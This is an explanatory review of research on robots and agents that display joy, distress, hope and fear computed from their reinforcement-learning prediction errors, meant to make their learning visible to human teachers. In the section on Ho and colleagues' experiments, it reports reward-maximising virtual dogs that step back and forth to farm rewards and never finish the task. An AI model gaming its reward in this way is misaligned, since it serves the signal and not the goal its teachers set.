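# Emotional displays by learning robots and agents as a way to make their learning visible

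## How an agent learns by reward, and what an onlooker cannot see

An emotional display by a learning robot is a facial expression, posture, movement, sound or phrase that people read as an emotion and that a program computes from the robot's learning. Software characters on a screen can have such displays too. The display is meant to let a person who watches or teaches the robot follow how the learning is going without looking at the code. Researchers have combined emotion with reinforcement learning, or learning by reward, since the late 1990s. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers that do so. Some of those papers use emotion inside the agent to make its learning more efficient, and others use it as a signal to people. How much such a signal could tell people depends on how the agent learns and how little of that learning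 they can see from outside.

### Learning by reward

An agent is any program or robot that chooses actions and learns from their results. In reinforcement learning, it starts in some state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. Each action brings a reward, a single number that can be positive or negative. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Its policy is its current way of choosing an action in each state.

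*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), for example, simulated a cleaning robot on an eight-by-eight grid with two patches of dirt, several vases and an exit. The robot received a reward of 0.5 for cleaning a patch, a penalty of 1.0 for breaking a vase, and a reward of 1.0 for reaching the exit. Its state consisted of the cell it was in and which patches it had already cleaned. With 64 cells and four possible combinations of cleaned patches, there were 256 states.

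Most moves on that grid earn nothing, so an agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason to prefer one empty cell to another. The agent therefore also keeps value estimates. Q(s,a) is its current estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The cleaning robot had γ = 0.95, so a reward ten steps further off counts for about 60% as much. With four moves in each state, the robot's table holds 1,024 estimates, which contain everything it has learned.

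Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. It must sometimes try other actions, which is called exploration, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries, and the one currently rated best may owe its rank to a lucky early result. The simplest method, which the cleaning robot uses, is to pick a random move with a small probability, here 0.1 at the start of training. The shortest walk between opposite corners of such a grid takes 14 moves, and at that probability about 77% of 14-move walks include at least one random pick. A robot that kept exploring at that rate would do something odd on many of its walks, however well it had learned.

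### One update, with numbers

After every step the agent compares its old estimate with a new one. The difference is the prediction error, technically the temporal-difference (TD) error, written δ:

δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state and a′ the next action. The first two terms make up the new estimate: what the step paid, plus the discounted value of where it led. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

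Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, fixes how large that part is. The cleaning robot had α = 0.1.

Suppose the robot stands beside a dirt patch, and its estimate for moving onto the patch is 0.40. It moves, earns 0.5, and the best action from the new cell has an estimate of 0.60. Then δ = 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.67, and the estimate rises to 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.467. If the patch held a vase instead of dirt, with a reward of −1.0 and the other numbers unchanged, δ would be −1.0 + 0.95 × 0.60 − 0.40 = −0.83, and the estimate would fall to 0.317. The sign of δ shows whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, and its size shows by how much. This is why Joost Broekens, who co-wrote several of the central papers, could propose treating joy and distress as prediction errors. When the estimates already predict a reward correctly, δ is zero, however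 large the reward is.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this family, uses the action with the highest estimate in the new state as a′, whatever the agent does next. SARSA uses the action the agent chooses next, so any reward it loses by exploring affects its estimates. Hilpert and colleagues print the SARSA form of the formula although their robot runs Q-learning, but the two give the same result whenever the next action is the one with the highest estimate. A model-based agent also learns which state and reward tend to follow each action, so it can simulate steps it has not taken and compute their prediction errors in advance.

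### The same move for two reasons

An onlooker can't see any of these numbers. Suppose the cleaning robot has a vase on its left and open floor on its right, and it goes left. Its estimates may be −0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, and it went left because of a random pick. Or poor training may have reversed the estimates, and it went left because left had the higher number.

Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, argue that reinforcement learning lacks transparency because an observer cannot tell why an agent takes an ineffective action. The action is acceptable if the agent is exploring, since it already rates another action higher, but needs correction if the agent chose it because of a bad estimate. In their example, a new household robot wanders around the bedroom. The owner thinks it is lost and steers it back to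 the living room, but it returns to the bedroom. The dealer explains by telephone that the robot is exploring and that this is normal, but the owner still does not know how long it will explore or whether it will really be lost the next time.

Over many runs, an onlooker could separate random exploration from mistakes caused by a wrong estimate by counting, because random moves scatter while a wrong estimate tends to produce the same mistake in the same place. But a teacher has to decide which it is after one move or a few. Exploration also doesn't have to be random. Curiosity-driven methods, including the household robot's, repeatedly send an agent back to places where it still has something to learn, and to an onlooker this looks like a repeated error.

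### Learning that behaviour does not show

Behaviour also lags behind learning, partly because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value responds only to the ranking of its estimates. Suppose a robot estimates a detour at 0.50 and a shortcut at 0.30, but the shortcut is really worth 1.0. Each time the robot tries the shortcut while exploring, the shortcut's estimate rises by a tenth of the remaining gap, to 0.37, 0.43, 0.49 and then 0.54. The first three updates cause no visible change, but after the fourth the robot takes the shortcut by default.

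The other reason is that value spreads backwards from a reward, one step at a time. If every estimate starts at zero and the robot walks the same corridor to the exit three times, with α and γ as before and no other reward on the way, the estimates for the move towards the exit are as follows.

| | Three moves from the exit | Two moves | One move |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first walk | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
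| After the second walk | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.190 |
| After the third walk | 0.0009 | 0.0266 | 0.271 |
| In the long run | 0.9025 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

When the robot first reaches the exit, it learns something about only one cell. If it then starts three moves away, it will wander as before, because all its estimates there are still equal.

The simulation by Hilpert and colleagues shows the same lag over a whole course of training. They ran 300 episodes, each a single attempt from start to finish, repeated the run with five random seeds, and tracked the average size of δ over the last few steps. The high peaks came within the first 2,400 steps, before the robot visibly began to earn rewards more often. Rewards levelled off from about step 2,500, but the prediction errors continued in slowly shrinking waves, even on bare floor where the robot earned nothing. Meanwhile, the largest error moved back from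 the exit towards the start. An onlooker who judged only by the rewards would have seen no progress at first, and would later have thought the robot had finished learning while its predictions were still changing.

Some of this is unavoidable, because an agent that starts with an empty table will make large prediction errors at its first rewards. A large error shows that the agent is correcting its estimates, not that it is competent. The grid is also tiny, but the update rule changes the agent's estimates before its behaviour changes, so that order should hold well beyond this grid.

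An onlooker can still get some idea of an agent's progress from its behaviour. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two learning robots. The viewers' ratings of progress broadly followed the real learning curves, though some viewers mistook exploration for a failure to learn.

### A teacher in the loop

Unlike an onlooker, a teacher who guesses wrong can harm the learning. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person gives feedback, advice or commands during training, often because trial and error alone is slow. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2026) sort the common teaching signals into four kinds: demonstrating the task, correcting a particular error, evaluating what the robot just did as good or bad, and ranking several attempts against each other. They assume that the teacher knows the task,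 but not that the teacher knows anything about robotics, machine learning or teaching.

An evaluation fits most easily into the formulas above, since a program can treat it as the reward r. But according to *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a teacher's feedback can modify the policy, the exploration or the value estimates as well as the reward function. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), cite evidence that guiding the exploration is the most natural approach and needs the least experience. It works by steering the agent away from actions that do not belong to a good policy, so it requires a person who can identify at least one policy that is close to the best. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency* warns that feedback applied directly to the policy may reduce exploration,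 which would leave the agent competent mainly in situations close to what the teacher showed it.

A teacher who cannot see whether an agent is exploring or making an error can hinder its learning. If the teacher mistakes exploration for error, each correction removes some of the experience the agent would have learned from. The teacher may also hold back a needed correction because an error looks like exploration, and the agent then acts on its bad estimate for longer.

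Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. In their example, a person shows a robot arm how to insert one leg of a chair but then cannot tell whether it will insert the others correctly or break them. The person can find out implicitly, by watching the arm try, or the designers can extract information from the learning process and show it explicitly. An emotional display computed from δ is an explicit signal.

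### Transparency, faithfulness and readability

Transparency is the extent to which a person can correctly tell what the agent is doing, why, and how its learning is going. Broekens and Chetouani similarly call for teachers to have intuitive access to the current state of the learning process. The word "correctly" is needed because a person can feel well informed and be wrong.

Signals that are not emotional can also help. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) reports a finding by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal that when a learning agent used its gaze to show which action it was about to take, people gave more informative rewards and the agent learned faster. Such gaze does not show whether the estimate behind the action is any good, but a display built on value estimates or prediction errors might.

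Whether it does depends on two properties that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how closely a display follows the learning variable it is meant to show. Readability is whether people take from the display what its designer meant. A lamp whose brightness tracks δ exactly is faithful, but a visitor who hasn't been told what the brightness represents can't read it. A robot that smiles at the end of every task is easy to read, since most people will take the smile to mean that things are going well, but the smile is not faithful because it would appear even if the robot's estimates were getting worse.

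Hilpert and colleagues list faithfulness and interpretability as separate design criteria. Interpretability is somewhat less demanding than readability, because it only requires that a signal correspond to a concept people grasp intuitively, such as an "aha" moment. A designer can argue for that without running a study. A researcher can also check faithfulness without participants, by logging the variable and the display and comparing them. To test readability, the researcher has to ask participants what they think the display means and compare their answers with the log. Hilpert and colleagues tested their signal only in simulation and leave it to future experiments to find out whether teachers would understand it.

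## The argument for emotional displays, and what people see without them

A lamp or a number on a screen could also show a prediction error, so a designer who wants a robot to smile or look distressed instead needs a reason. Broekens and Chetouani give one in a position paper that appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2021. It contains no new experiment. Their argument has five steps:

1. People who teach a robot need to know how its learning is going.
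2. The robot's behaviour does not show them.
3. People read emotional expressions easily, as parents do with infants.
4. A program can compute emotions from the learning process itself.
5. A robot that shows those emotions will therefore make its learning transparent, and people will teach it better.

Teachers need to know how a robot's learning is going because what they see affects how they teach next. Broekens and Chetouani cite work by MacGlashan and colleagues, who found that people's feedback depends on the policy the agent is currently following. Designers of interactive learning also tend to assume an expert teacher, whereas Broekens and Chetouani want robots that children and elderly people can teach. They also claim that exploration looks the same from outside as acting on a bad estimate, as the household robot illustrated.

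The comparison with infants comes from developmental psychology. A child's expression helps an adult understand how the child is doing while it learns, and the child learns from the adult's expression whether what just happened was good or bad. Infants do this with only a few emotions, starting with distress and pleasure and adding fear at seven or eight months. But parents know their child, and they know from their own lives what makes people unhappy. A robot's distress would come from a negative prediction error, which most people have never heard of, so they may recognise the sad face without knowing what it is about. Broekens and Chetouani also cite an experiment in which people preferred an expressive robot that made a mistake and tried to correct it over a more efficient robot that expressed nothing. This preference doesn't show what people understood about the robots.

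Broekens and Chetouani compute emotions using Broekens's TDRL theory of emotion, which treats emotions as manifestations of prediction errors. Joy is a positive error, distress is a negative error, and hope and fear are errors the agent anticipates. Other designers have computed emotions from simulated drives such as hunger, or triggered them with events such as bumping into a wall. Broekens and Chetouani prefer prediction errors because they require only the rewards and value estimates that the agent already has. Broekens and his co-workers have tested this way of computing emotions in simulation.

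The last step is the prediction that, with a display, the user could compare how well the robot is doing by its own estimates with how well it seems to be doing, and then decide whether to step in. Broekens and Chetouani concede that it is unclear which benefits to expect in which tasks, and they leave later studies to confirm or refute the idea. The prediction could fail even if the first four steps are true, for instance if people took the robot's distress as a complaint about them.

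### The robot in the bedroom

Broekens and Chetouani retell the story of the household robot with emotional displays added. The robot expresses joy as it wanders around the bedroom, and the owner concludes it is learning something useful. When the owner steers it towards the living room anyway, it expresses distress, then fear as the steering continues. The owner lets go. The robot returns to the bedroom looking happy, and the owner decides it has not finished exploring. When the owner asks for a drink, the robot expresses hope and leaves the room, and the owner decides it was never lost.

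A third version of the story describes the robot's computations. The robot is in a curiosity-driven mode, in which it earns reward by reducing its uncertainty about a place. It has already learned the living room, so it moves on to the bedroom, where it gets positive prediction errors and shows them as joy. When the owner steers it, its uncertainty shrinks less than it predicted, so the errors become negative. As the steering continues, the robot predicts more negative errors, and the display changes to fear. The request for a drink switches the robot to its task, where it predicts about a 50% chance of a very high reward and shows that prediction as hope.

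The joy in this story depends on the curiosity mode. The cleaning robot from the earlier examples gets no reward for entering an empty cell. If all its estimates start at zero, its prediction error is δ = 0 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 = 0 at every step as it first wanders across bare floor. A display computed from these errors would stay blank during the kind of behaviour that worried the owner.

Broekens and Chetouani also leave out the case in which the robot really is making a mistake, although the owner's problem is to tell that case from exploration. Prediction errors do not always distinguish the two. Suppose the earlier robot, which keeps to a detour because it undervalues a shortcut, values the detour correctly. A teacher should step in, but the detour turns out as the robot expected, so δ is zero and the face stays neutral. The face would also stay neutral if the robot explored an action that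 it correctly rated as poor. Joy would appear only when the robot tried the shortcut, and by then it would already be correcting the mistake.

### What onlookers infer from behaviour alone

Researchers can test the claim that behaviour hides learning by showing people an agent's behaviour and asking them about its learning. Hilpert and colleagues did this in *Can You See How I Learn?*, first interviewing nine people, five of them students with some experience of reinforcement learning. The participants watched a Q-learning agent find its way across a simulated frozen lake and said aloud what they thought was happening. Of their 264 statements, 127 fell under four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, its decision making and its learning mechanisms.

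Remarks about the agent's feelings were too rare to form a theme. People may read emotions easily when someone shows them, but these viewers seldom used emotion to explain an agent that showed none. They described it in human terms, however, such as memorising and realising. Hilpert and colleagues suspect that their materials encouraged this, since the agent looked like a small person and one question asked about its "brain".

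The second study was larger and preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly registered their plan before collecting data. Its 34 participants, recruited online, watched the cleaning robot and a simulated arm that learned to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. The arm used a neural network instead of a table of estimates. Each learner appeared in three videos, from early, middle and late training. After each video, participants answered one question on each of the four themes, giving 816 responses in total. The researchers divided these into 1,105 statements and found the same four themes. Under each theme, some participants denied that the robot had the quality in question.

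| Theme | Statements in the interviews | What viewers of the two robots typically inferred | A denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | It wants to clean the dirt, avoid the furniture or move efficiently | "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind" |
| Knowledge | 36 | It knows the layout, or what furniture is | "does not seem to have enough knowledge" |
| Decision making | 50 | It repeats what worked, or aims for an outcome | "I don't think the robot is making decisions" |
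| Learning mechanisms | 18 | It learns by trial and error, from feedback or by reasoning | "I see no evidence of learning here" |

The participants also rated each robot's progress, and their ratings rose from video to video in both tasks. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as faster later, and the robots' actual learning curves crossed in the same way. Taken at face value, this counts against the claim that behaviour does not show how learning is going.

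The test conditions, though, made it easier to see learning in the robots' behaviour. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 episodes, and viewers saw a 94-second time-lapse recorded at intervals of 500 episodes. An owner at home would see a few attempts in a row, with hardly any change between them. The participants had also read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards, which few owners would have. The researchers had added the dirt patches partly to make progress easier to see.

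The ratings matched learning curves that Hilpert and colleagues drew from cumulative reward, which measures how well a robot performs. As the corridor example showed, value estimates can change for several attempts before performance does. The ratings therefore show that people can follow a robot's performance, but give little evidence about whether people notice the learning that happens before performance changes.

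Before designing Insight, a signal of how much a robot has recently learned, Hilpert and colleagues re-examined participants' earlier answers for misunderstandings worth correcting. Viewers mistook exploration for a failure to learn and overlooked gradual improvement. When the robot made an error on its third attempt, one viewer thought it had lost the knowledge it had gained. Others misjudged which of the robot's subgoals mattered, for example by assuming its main aim was to avoid furniture. The researchers conclude that people equate visible success with learning.

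They illustrate these patterns with quotations but give no frequencies, so it is hard to tell how common the misunderstandings were. Some of the quotations are also not obviously wrong. One viewer wrote that "An accidental movement reached the goal", which is a fair account of how a Q-learning agent first finds an exit, though such viewers miss that the accident has changed one of the agent's estimates.

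### What teachers do with what they see

The onlookers could not influence the robots, but participants in an older experiment could influence the agent they watched. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a character in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie was a Q-learning agent in a world of about 10,000 states. The teachers could use the mouse to send her a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could attach it to an object such as the bowl. The learning algorithm ignored which object, if any, a reward was attached to.

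All but one of the teachers succeeded, but they did not use rewards in the way the algorithm was designed for. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. On average 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most teachers already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing little right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her. They also suggest that people may have felt ignored and stopped punishing because a Q-learning agent doesn't react visibly to a punishment.

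Many teachers worked out from Sophie's behaviour alone that she improved in jumps, and they called her a "stage" learner. This describes Q-learning correctly, and it is evidence against any strong claim that behaviour hides learning. But the teachers took time to understand how she learned. They gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, and explained in interviews that they had come to see that their feedback helped even when Sophie did not respond at once. A Q-learning agent benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so the teachers gave rewards least often when they would have helped most, apparently because they couldn't yet see any effect. This is the best support in these studies for the claim that teachers need to know how the learning is going, and Thomaz and colleagues called for agents that reveal more of their internal state.

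Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people use rewards as incentives at all in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). Their participants trained virtual dogs to walk along a path of four moves to a house without entering the garden. Suppose a teacher gives 0.5 for each of the first three moves, 1.0 for entering the house and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, walking straight in is worth 0.5 + 0.475 + 0.451 + 0.857 = 2.28, while stepping forward and back along the path for ever is worth 5.13. A dog that maximises reward will therefore never go in, but a dog that takes each reward as a message that the move was right will.

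In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 isolated moves, on a scale from an electric shock to treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that contained at least one loop of this kind. Ho and colleagues then ran three interactive versions with 180 people each, in which a dog (a child in one version) learned from the feedback as it came. Participants successfully taught the agents that treated feedback as a message. The reward-maximising agents learned to stay on the path but generally did not learn to finish the task, and participants did not cut the rewards that those agents were exploiting.

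These results count more against the idea of rewards as incentives than for any single alternative. Only 15 of the 39 people in the first experiment rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even in the wrong direction, which neither theory had predicted. People also gave smaller rewards as a dog improved. In one version, after seven days of perfect performance, the total reward for going round the largest loop was no longer measurably above zero.

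Later work supports the same view. *Punishment*, a set of experiments on how people influence each other, found that people expect a punishment that carries a message but imposes no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that imposes a loss. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed what the 34 onlookers said they would do to help the robots. Rewards and punishments were only one of five methods. The others were correcting, demonstrating, supplying information such as a map, and deliberately leaving the robot alone.

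One thing that made these people want to intervene was seeing the robot apparently wander aimlessly until it stumbled into dirt, which Hilpert and colleagues class as a perceived consistent failure. The owner in the bedroom thought experiment reacted to the same sight. The 204 answers are statements of intention from people who could not act on them, but they make the owner's reaction more plausible. They also show that people consider leaving the robot alone, which was the right choice in the bedroom, without any display to prompt them.

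### How much room this leaves for a display

In another of Ho and colleagues' experiments, people judged a dog's current ability more accurately than its recent improvement. Over eight days, 37 people trained the dog and rated its ability after each day. The dog's moves followed a script and became less random from day to day whatever the participants did. The ability ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the script, but ratings of how much the dog had improved since the day before had a correlation of only 0.44 with the real change. A repetition with 41 people gave 0.93 and 0.49. Part of the difference is probably statistical, because a change between two days is harder to estimate from a handful of moves than the level on one day, and people watching a robot learn at home face the same difficulty.

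The participants also believed they were teaching the dog. On a five-point scale of how responsive it was to their feedback, nobody chose the lowest point and the average was 3.45, although the dog was not learning from them. All 37 rated their own training above the middle of a seven-point scale. Sophie's teachers had made the opposite mistake at first, when they gave few rewards to an agent that was learning from every one. Both groups were misled because they judged the effect of their teaching by whether the behaviour improved.

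A display that only showed how well a robot performs would therefore mostly repeat what people can already see. It could add more by reacting to a single step before the behaviour changes, or by showing a teacher that feedback has changed an estimate. Prediction errors are at least suited to this, because Sophie had one at every update, whereas a scripted dog has none.

Emotional displays would not help with the misunderstanding that Ho and colleagues found, in which teachers are wrong about what the agent does with a reward. A dog that discovers it can earn praise by stepping back and forth gets more reward than it expected. A display based on its prediction errors would show joy, and a teacher who took the joy to mean the lesson was going well would keep praising the dog.

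## Joy, distress, hope and fear computed from prediction errors

An elicitation rule turns a learning variable into a named emotion with an intensity. For displays based on prediction errors, the rule comes from the TDRL theory. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) sets out this theory in full. The rules for joy and distress are one line each, but Broekens and his co-workers found hope and fear harder to define and replaced their earlier definition in 2016.

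### The four definitions

Joy is a positive prediction error and distress is a negative one. The size of the error gives the intensity. Broekens and Chetouani write this for Q-learning as:

if δ > 0, joy = δ

if δ < 0, distress = δ

Here δ is the usual prediction error, and a′ is the best-rated next action. Both emotions concern a step the agent has just taken, and any agent that learns from prediction errors can compute them.

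Hope is the anticipation of a positive prediction error, and fear is the anticipation of a negative one. Only a model-based agent can simulate steps ahead, so the cleaning robot, which has no model, can have joy and distress but not hope or fear. Broekens illustrates the difference with two family photographs. In one, a six-year-old boy climbs rocks without fear. In the other, his mother holds him at the edge of a ravine and is afraid, although the rocks were more dangerous. She is afraid because she imagines a fall, which contains a large negative prediction error, while the boy does not imagine slipping.

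In 2016 Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a formula. They started from a theory by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, in which the intensity of an emotion is the strength of a belief multiplied by the desirability of what the person believes. For joy the belief has strength 1, because the step has already happened. For hope it is a probability:

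hope(s₀) = the largest value, over all reachable states s′, of P(s′) × [R + γᵈV(s′) − V(s₀)]

P(s′) is the probability of getting from the present state s₀ to s′, R is the discounted reward along the way, d is the number of steps, and V(s) is the highest estimate in state s. The part in brackets is a prediction error over several steps. Fear is calculated from the most negative product instead of the largest. P(s′) depends on both chance in the environment and how the agent chooses its moves.

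The formula identifies a single future state, so the agent can report which event it hopes for or fears. Moerland and colleagues think a robot's anticipatory emotions will make sense to people only if it can do this.

### Joy in a two-step corridor

Suppose a robot walks down a corridor in two steps and receives a reward of 1 at the end. Its learning rate is α = 0.5, its discount is γ = 0.9, and all its estimates start at 0. On the first run, the first step produces no error, because it brings no reward and leads to a cell that the robot also estimates at 0. The last step brings a reward of 1 where the robot predicted 0, so the error is δ = 1 and the robot raises its estimate for the cell it just left to 0.5. On the second run, the first step leads to that cell, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45.

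| Run | Joy at the first step | Joy at the last step | Estimate for the first step afterwards | Estimate for the last step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

As the robot practises, its joy fades and comes earlier in the run. From the third run on, it shows more joy when it sets off than when it collects the reward.

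If someone removes the reward before the fifth run, the last step gives δ = 0 − 0.94 = −0.94, which is distress almost as strong as the joy of the first success. On the sixth run, the distress already begins at the first step, at −0.31. Broekens describes the same sequence in a person who gives someone flowers. The giver feels less joy at the reaction each time, and feels distress when there is no reaction.

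How quickly the joy fades depends on the algorithm as well as the task. The agent that Moerland and colleagues built stores its observations in a model and uses each new one to correct the estimates for earlier states immediately. In this corridor, it would set the two estimates to 0.9 and 1 after a single run. It would show joy once, at the first reward, and nothing from the second run on. Two robots that behaved identically could therefore display different emotions, and an owner used to one would misjudge the other.

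### Hope as the value of a place

The earlier definition of hope and fear, in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning* (Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker, 2014), was simpler. Hope was a positive V(s), the learned value of the current state, and fear was a negative V(s). Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker kept this definition in *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015), reasoning that hope and fear, like a learned value, are about future gains or losses.

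The two definitions give different results for a robot in a safe, familiar place that reliably leads to good outcomes. For example, after a thousand runs with the reward in position, the start of the corridor has a value of 0.9. The robot shows strong hope every time it stands there under the earlier definition, but under the later one it simulates the walk, finds an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and shows no hope.

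Broekens prefers the second result because people do not hope for or fear things they know completely and are used to. Moerland and colleagues also object to the earlier definition because a value averages good and bad futures into one number. Suppose the reward now arrives on only 70% of runs. The value of the start settles at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the earlier definition gives a hope of 0.63 and no fear. The later definition gives a hope of 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.63) = 0.19 and a fear of 0.3 × (0 − 0.63) = −0.19.

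The later definition separates the two prospects but makes them equally strong. The weighted errors always cancel when there are two possible outcomes, the estimates have settled, and the robot's own moves are certain. At odds of 99 to 1, the robot's hope and fear would each be about 0.01, whereas a person with a 99% chance of a prize would surely be more hopeful than afraid.

Another weakness of the earlier definition is that the sign of a value depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. If a robot loses 0.01 reward for every move until it reaches its charging dock, every state on the way has a negative value. The robot would show fear for the whole trip, although nothing bad can happen to it. Moerland and colleagues note that prediction errors are robust against shifts in the zero point.

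The later definition is therefore mostly better as an account of human hope, but the choice is less clear for someone watching a robot. Under the later definition, a robot in a familiar good place looks the same as a robot stuck in a familiar bad one, because neither anticipates any error. A display of value would tell them apart. Broekens suggests that value might correspond to mood, which lasts longer and is less intense than an emotion, but says this needs further investigation.

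The definition of joy changed too. Jacobs and colleagues computed it as

joy = [r + V(s′) − V(s)] × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of the transition that has just occurred. The second factor makes unlikely events more intense. It also removes joy from any world without chance. Once the robot has learned that each move in the corridor always has the same result, P is 1 and joy is 0, whatever the prediction error.

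The first factor compares the outcome with the value of the state, whereas the 2018 definition compares it with the estimate for the action that the agent took. Broekens says in a footnote that this difference is unimportant for the argument, but it matters for transparency. Suppose the best move from some cell has an estimate of 0.6, and the robot explores another move that it correctly rates at 0.2. The error is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 if the formula uses the action's estimate, and the robot shows nothing. The error is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 if the formula uses the state's value, and the robot shows distress (before the factor for P shrinks it). A robot that follows a wrong estimate and gets the result it predicted has an error of 0 under both formulas. The older formula, which uses the state's value, could therefore separate exploration from a mistake in some cases where the newer one cannot. However,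 an owner who sees the distress might not understand that the robot already knew a better move, and might try to rescue it.

### What the simulations found

Jacobs and colleagues tested their definitions on an agent that collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants. Joy weakened when the agent received the same reward repeatedly. Fear also weakened over time, which Jacobs and colleagues compare to what psychologists call new learning, in which a person still remembers the frightening outcome but other outcomes come to outweigh it. Joy and distress became more intense when the results of actions were made more random. The researchers could not confirm the prediction that lower expectations reduce hope and make joy or distress stronger.

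These experiments grew out of Jacobs's (2013) master's thesis, *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions*, which also included emotions that arise when an earlier hope or fear is confirmed or contradicted. The 2015 paper also reports that the model reproduced habituation and extinction.

Moerland and colleagues tried the later definition in three small worlds. In the first, a taxi agent had to deliver a passenger. A successful drop-off gave a reward of 1, but 30% of drop-offs failed and gave -0.1. The agent first succeeded at around step 400. It showed no hope afterwards because it had not yet seen a drop-off fail and so predicted success with certainty. Around step 500 a drop-off failed, and from then on the agent's hope rose each time it approached the destination. The failure made hope possible because, under this definition, a success can be better than predicted only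 when it is uncertain.

In the second world the agent had to walk to a goal, and the shortest route ran along a cliff. Falling cost 1, reaching the goal earned 0.02, and every other move cost 0.001. On the cells at the edge the agent slipped in each direction with a probability of 0.01, so the best route kept one row further away. The computed fear increased as the agent came closer to the cliff, as one would hope. It also depended on several things that have nothing to do with the danger:

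- **The amount of simulation.** An agent that simulated 100 paths of up to four steps detected the cliff from all four distances tested. With paths of only two steps, or with only 15 paths, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four cells away.
- **The method of exploration.** An agent that explored by picking random moves was most afraid right at the edge, because a random move could take it over. Another agent chose moves more often the higher it rated them. It never considered stepping off, but it did consider the slippery cells, so it was more afraid than the first agent at larger distances.
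- **The scale of the rewards.** In early versions the fall was not costly enough compared with an ordinary step. Far from the cliff, the agent feared taking a step back more than it feared the fall, because a step back was a small loss but a likely one.

Moerland and colleagues admit that it is not very reasonable for a robot to fear walking off a cliff by its own choice. They also call their final ratio of 1,000 between a fall and a step debatable. Because of these dependencies, a robot that looks calm to an observer may be safe or may not have looked far enough ahead.

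The third world was a version of the game Pacman, with one ghost and one pellet to capture. Moerland and colleagues expected hope to grow as Pacman approached the pellet, but it peaked just before the corners, where Pacman was about to find out whether the ghost was waiting. There was little hope next to the pellet, because Pacman was almost certain to get it. They think this makes the signal plausible, because it marks the places where things might change. However, an observer who took hope to mean that Pacman was close to the pellet would be wrong.

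*Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error* (Broekens and Baarslag, 2014) compared realistic and optimistic ways of calculating the prediction error in simulations. The optimistic agents took more risks, kept gambling, and had less fear and more intense joy. Such an agent's joy follows its prediction errors exactly, but the calculation of those errors is biased.

Broekens extends the theory to disappointment and relief by treating them as corrections. A lottery player becomes happier with each matching number, since each makes the prize more likely. If the last number is wrong, the player has to give up all of that expectation at once. This negative error is disappointment, and relief is the reverse. Both require the agent to remember what it had anticipated; without that memory, it would have only distress or joy. *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret* (Broekens and Dai,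 2019) also applies the theory to regret. According to *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023), Broekens and Dai judged the emotion's plausibility by a theoretical analysis of the simulated intensities, as was done in the work on hope and fear.

### How much a likeness to human emotion proves

These tests compare the signals' curves with what psychologists know about emotions. Jacobs and colleagues explicitly adopt this standard, saying that the more closely a signal reproduces the dynamics of an emotion in humans and animals, the more valid it is to name the signal after that emotion.

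The model could hardly fail several of the tests. In the corridor, the error at the last step halves on every run because α is 0.5. Any learning rate between 0 and 1 would make it shrink as long as the reward stays the same, so the habituation of joy follows from the update rule. Hope defined as a value also has to come after joy, because every value starts at zero and only a prediction error can change it. Nor does fading during training show that a variable represents joy, because many other variables fade too, such as the probability of exploration, which designers often lower as an agent learns. The prediction about lowered expectations was a harder test, and it is the one that Jacobs and colleagues could not confirm.

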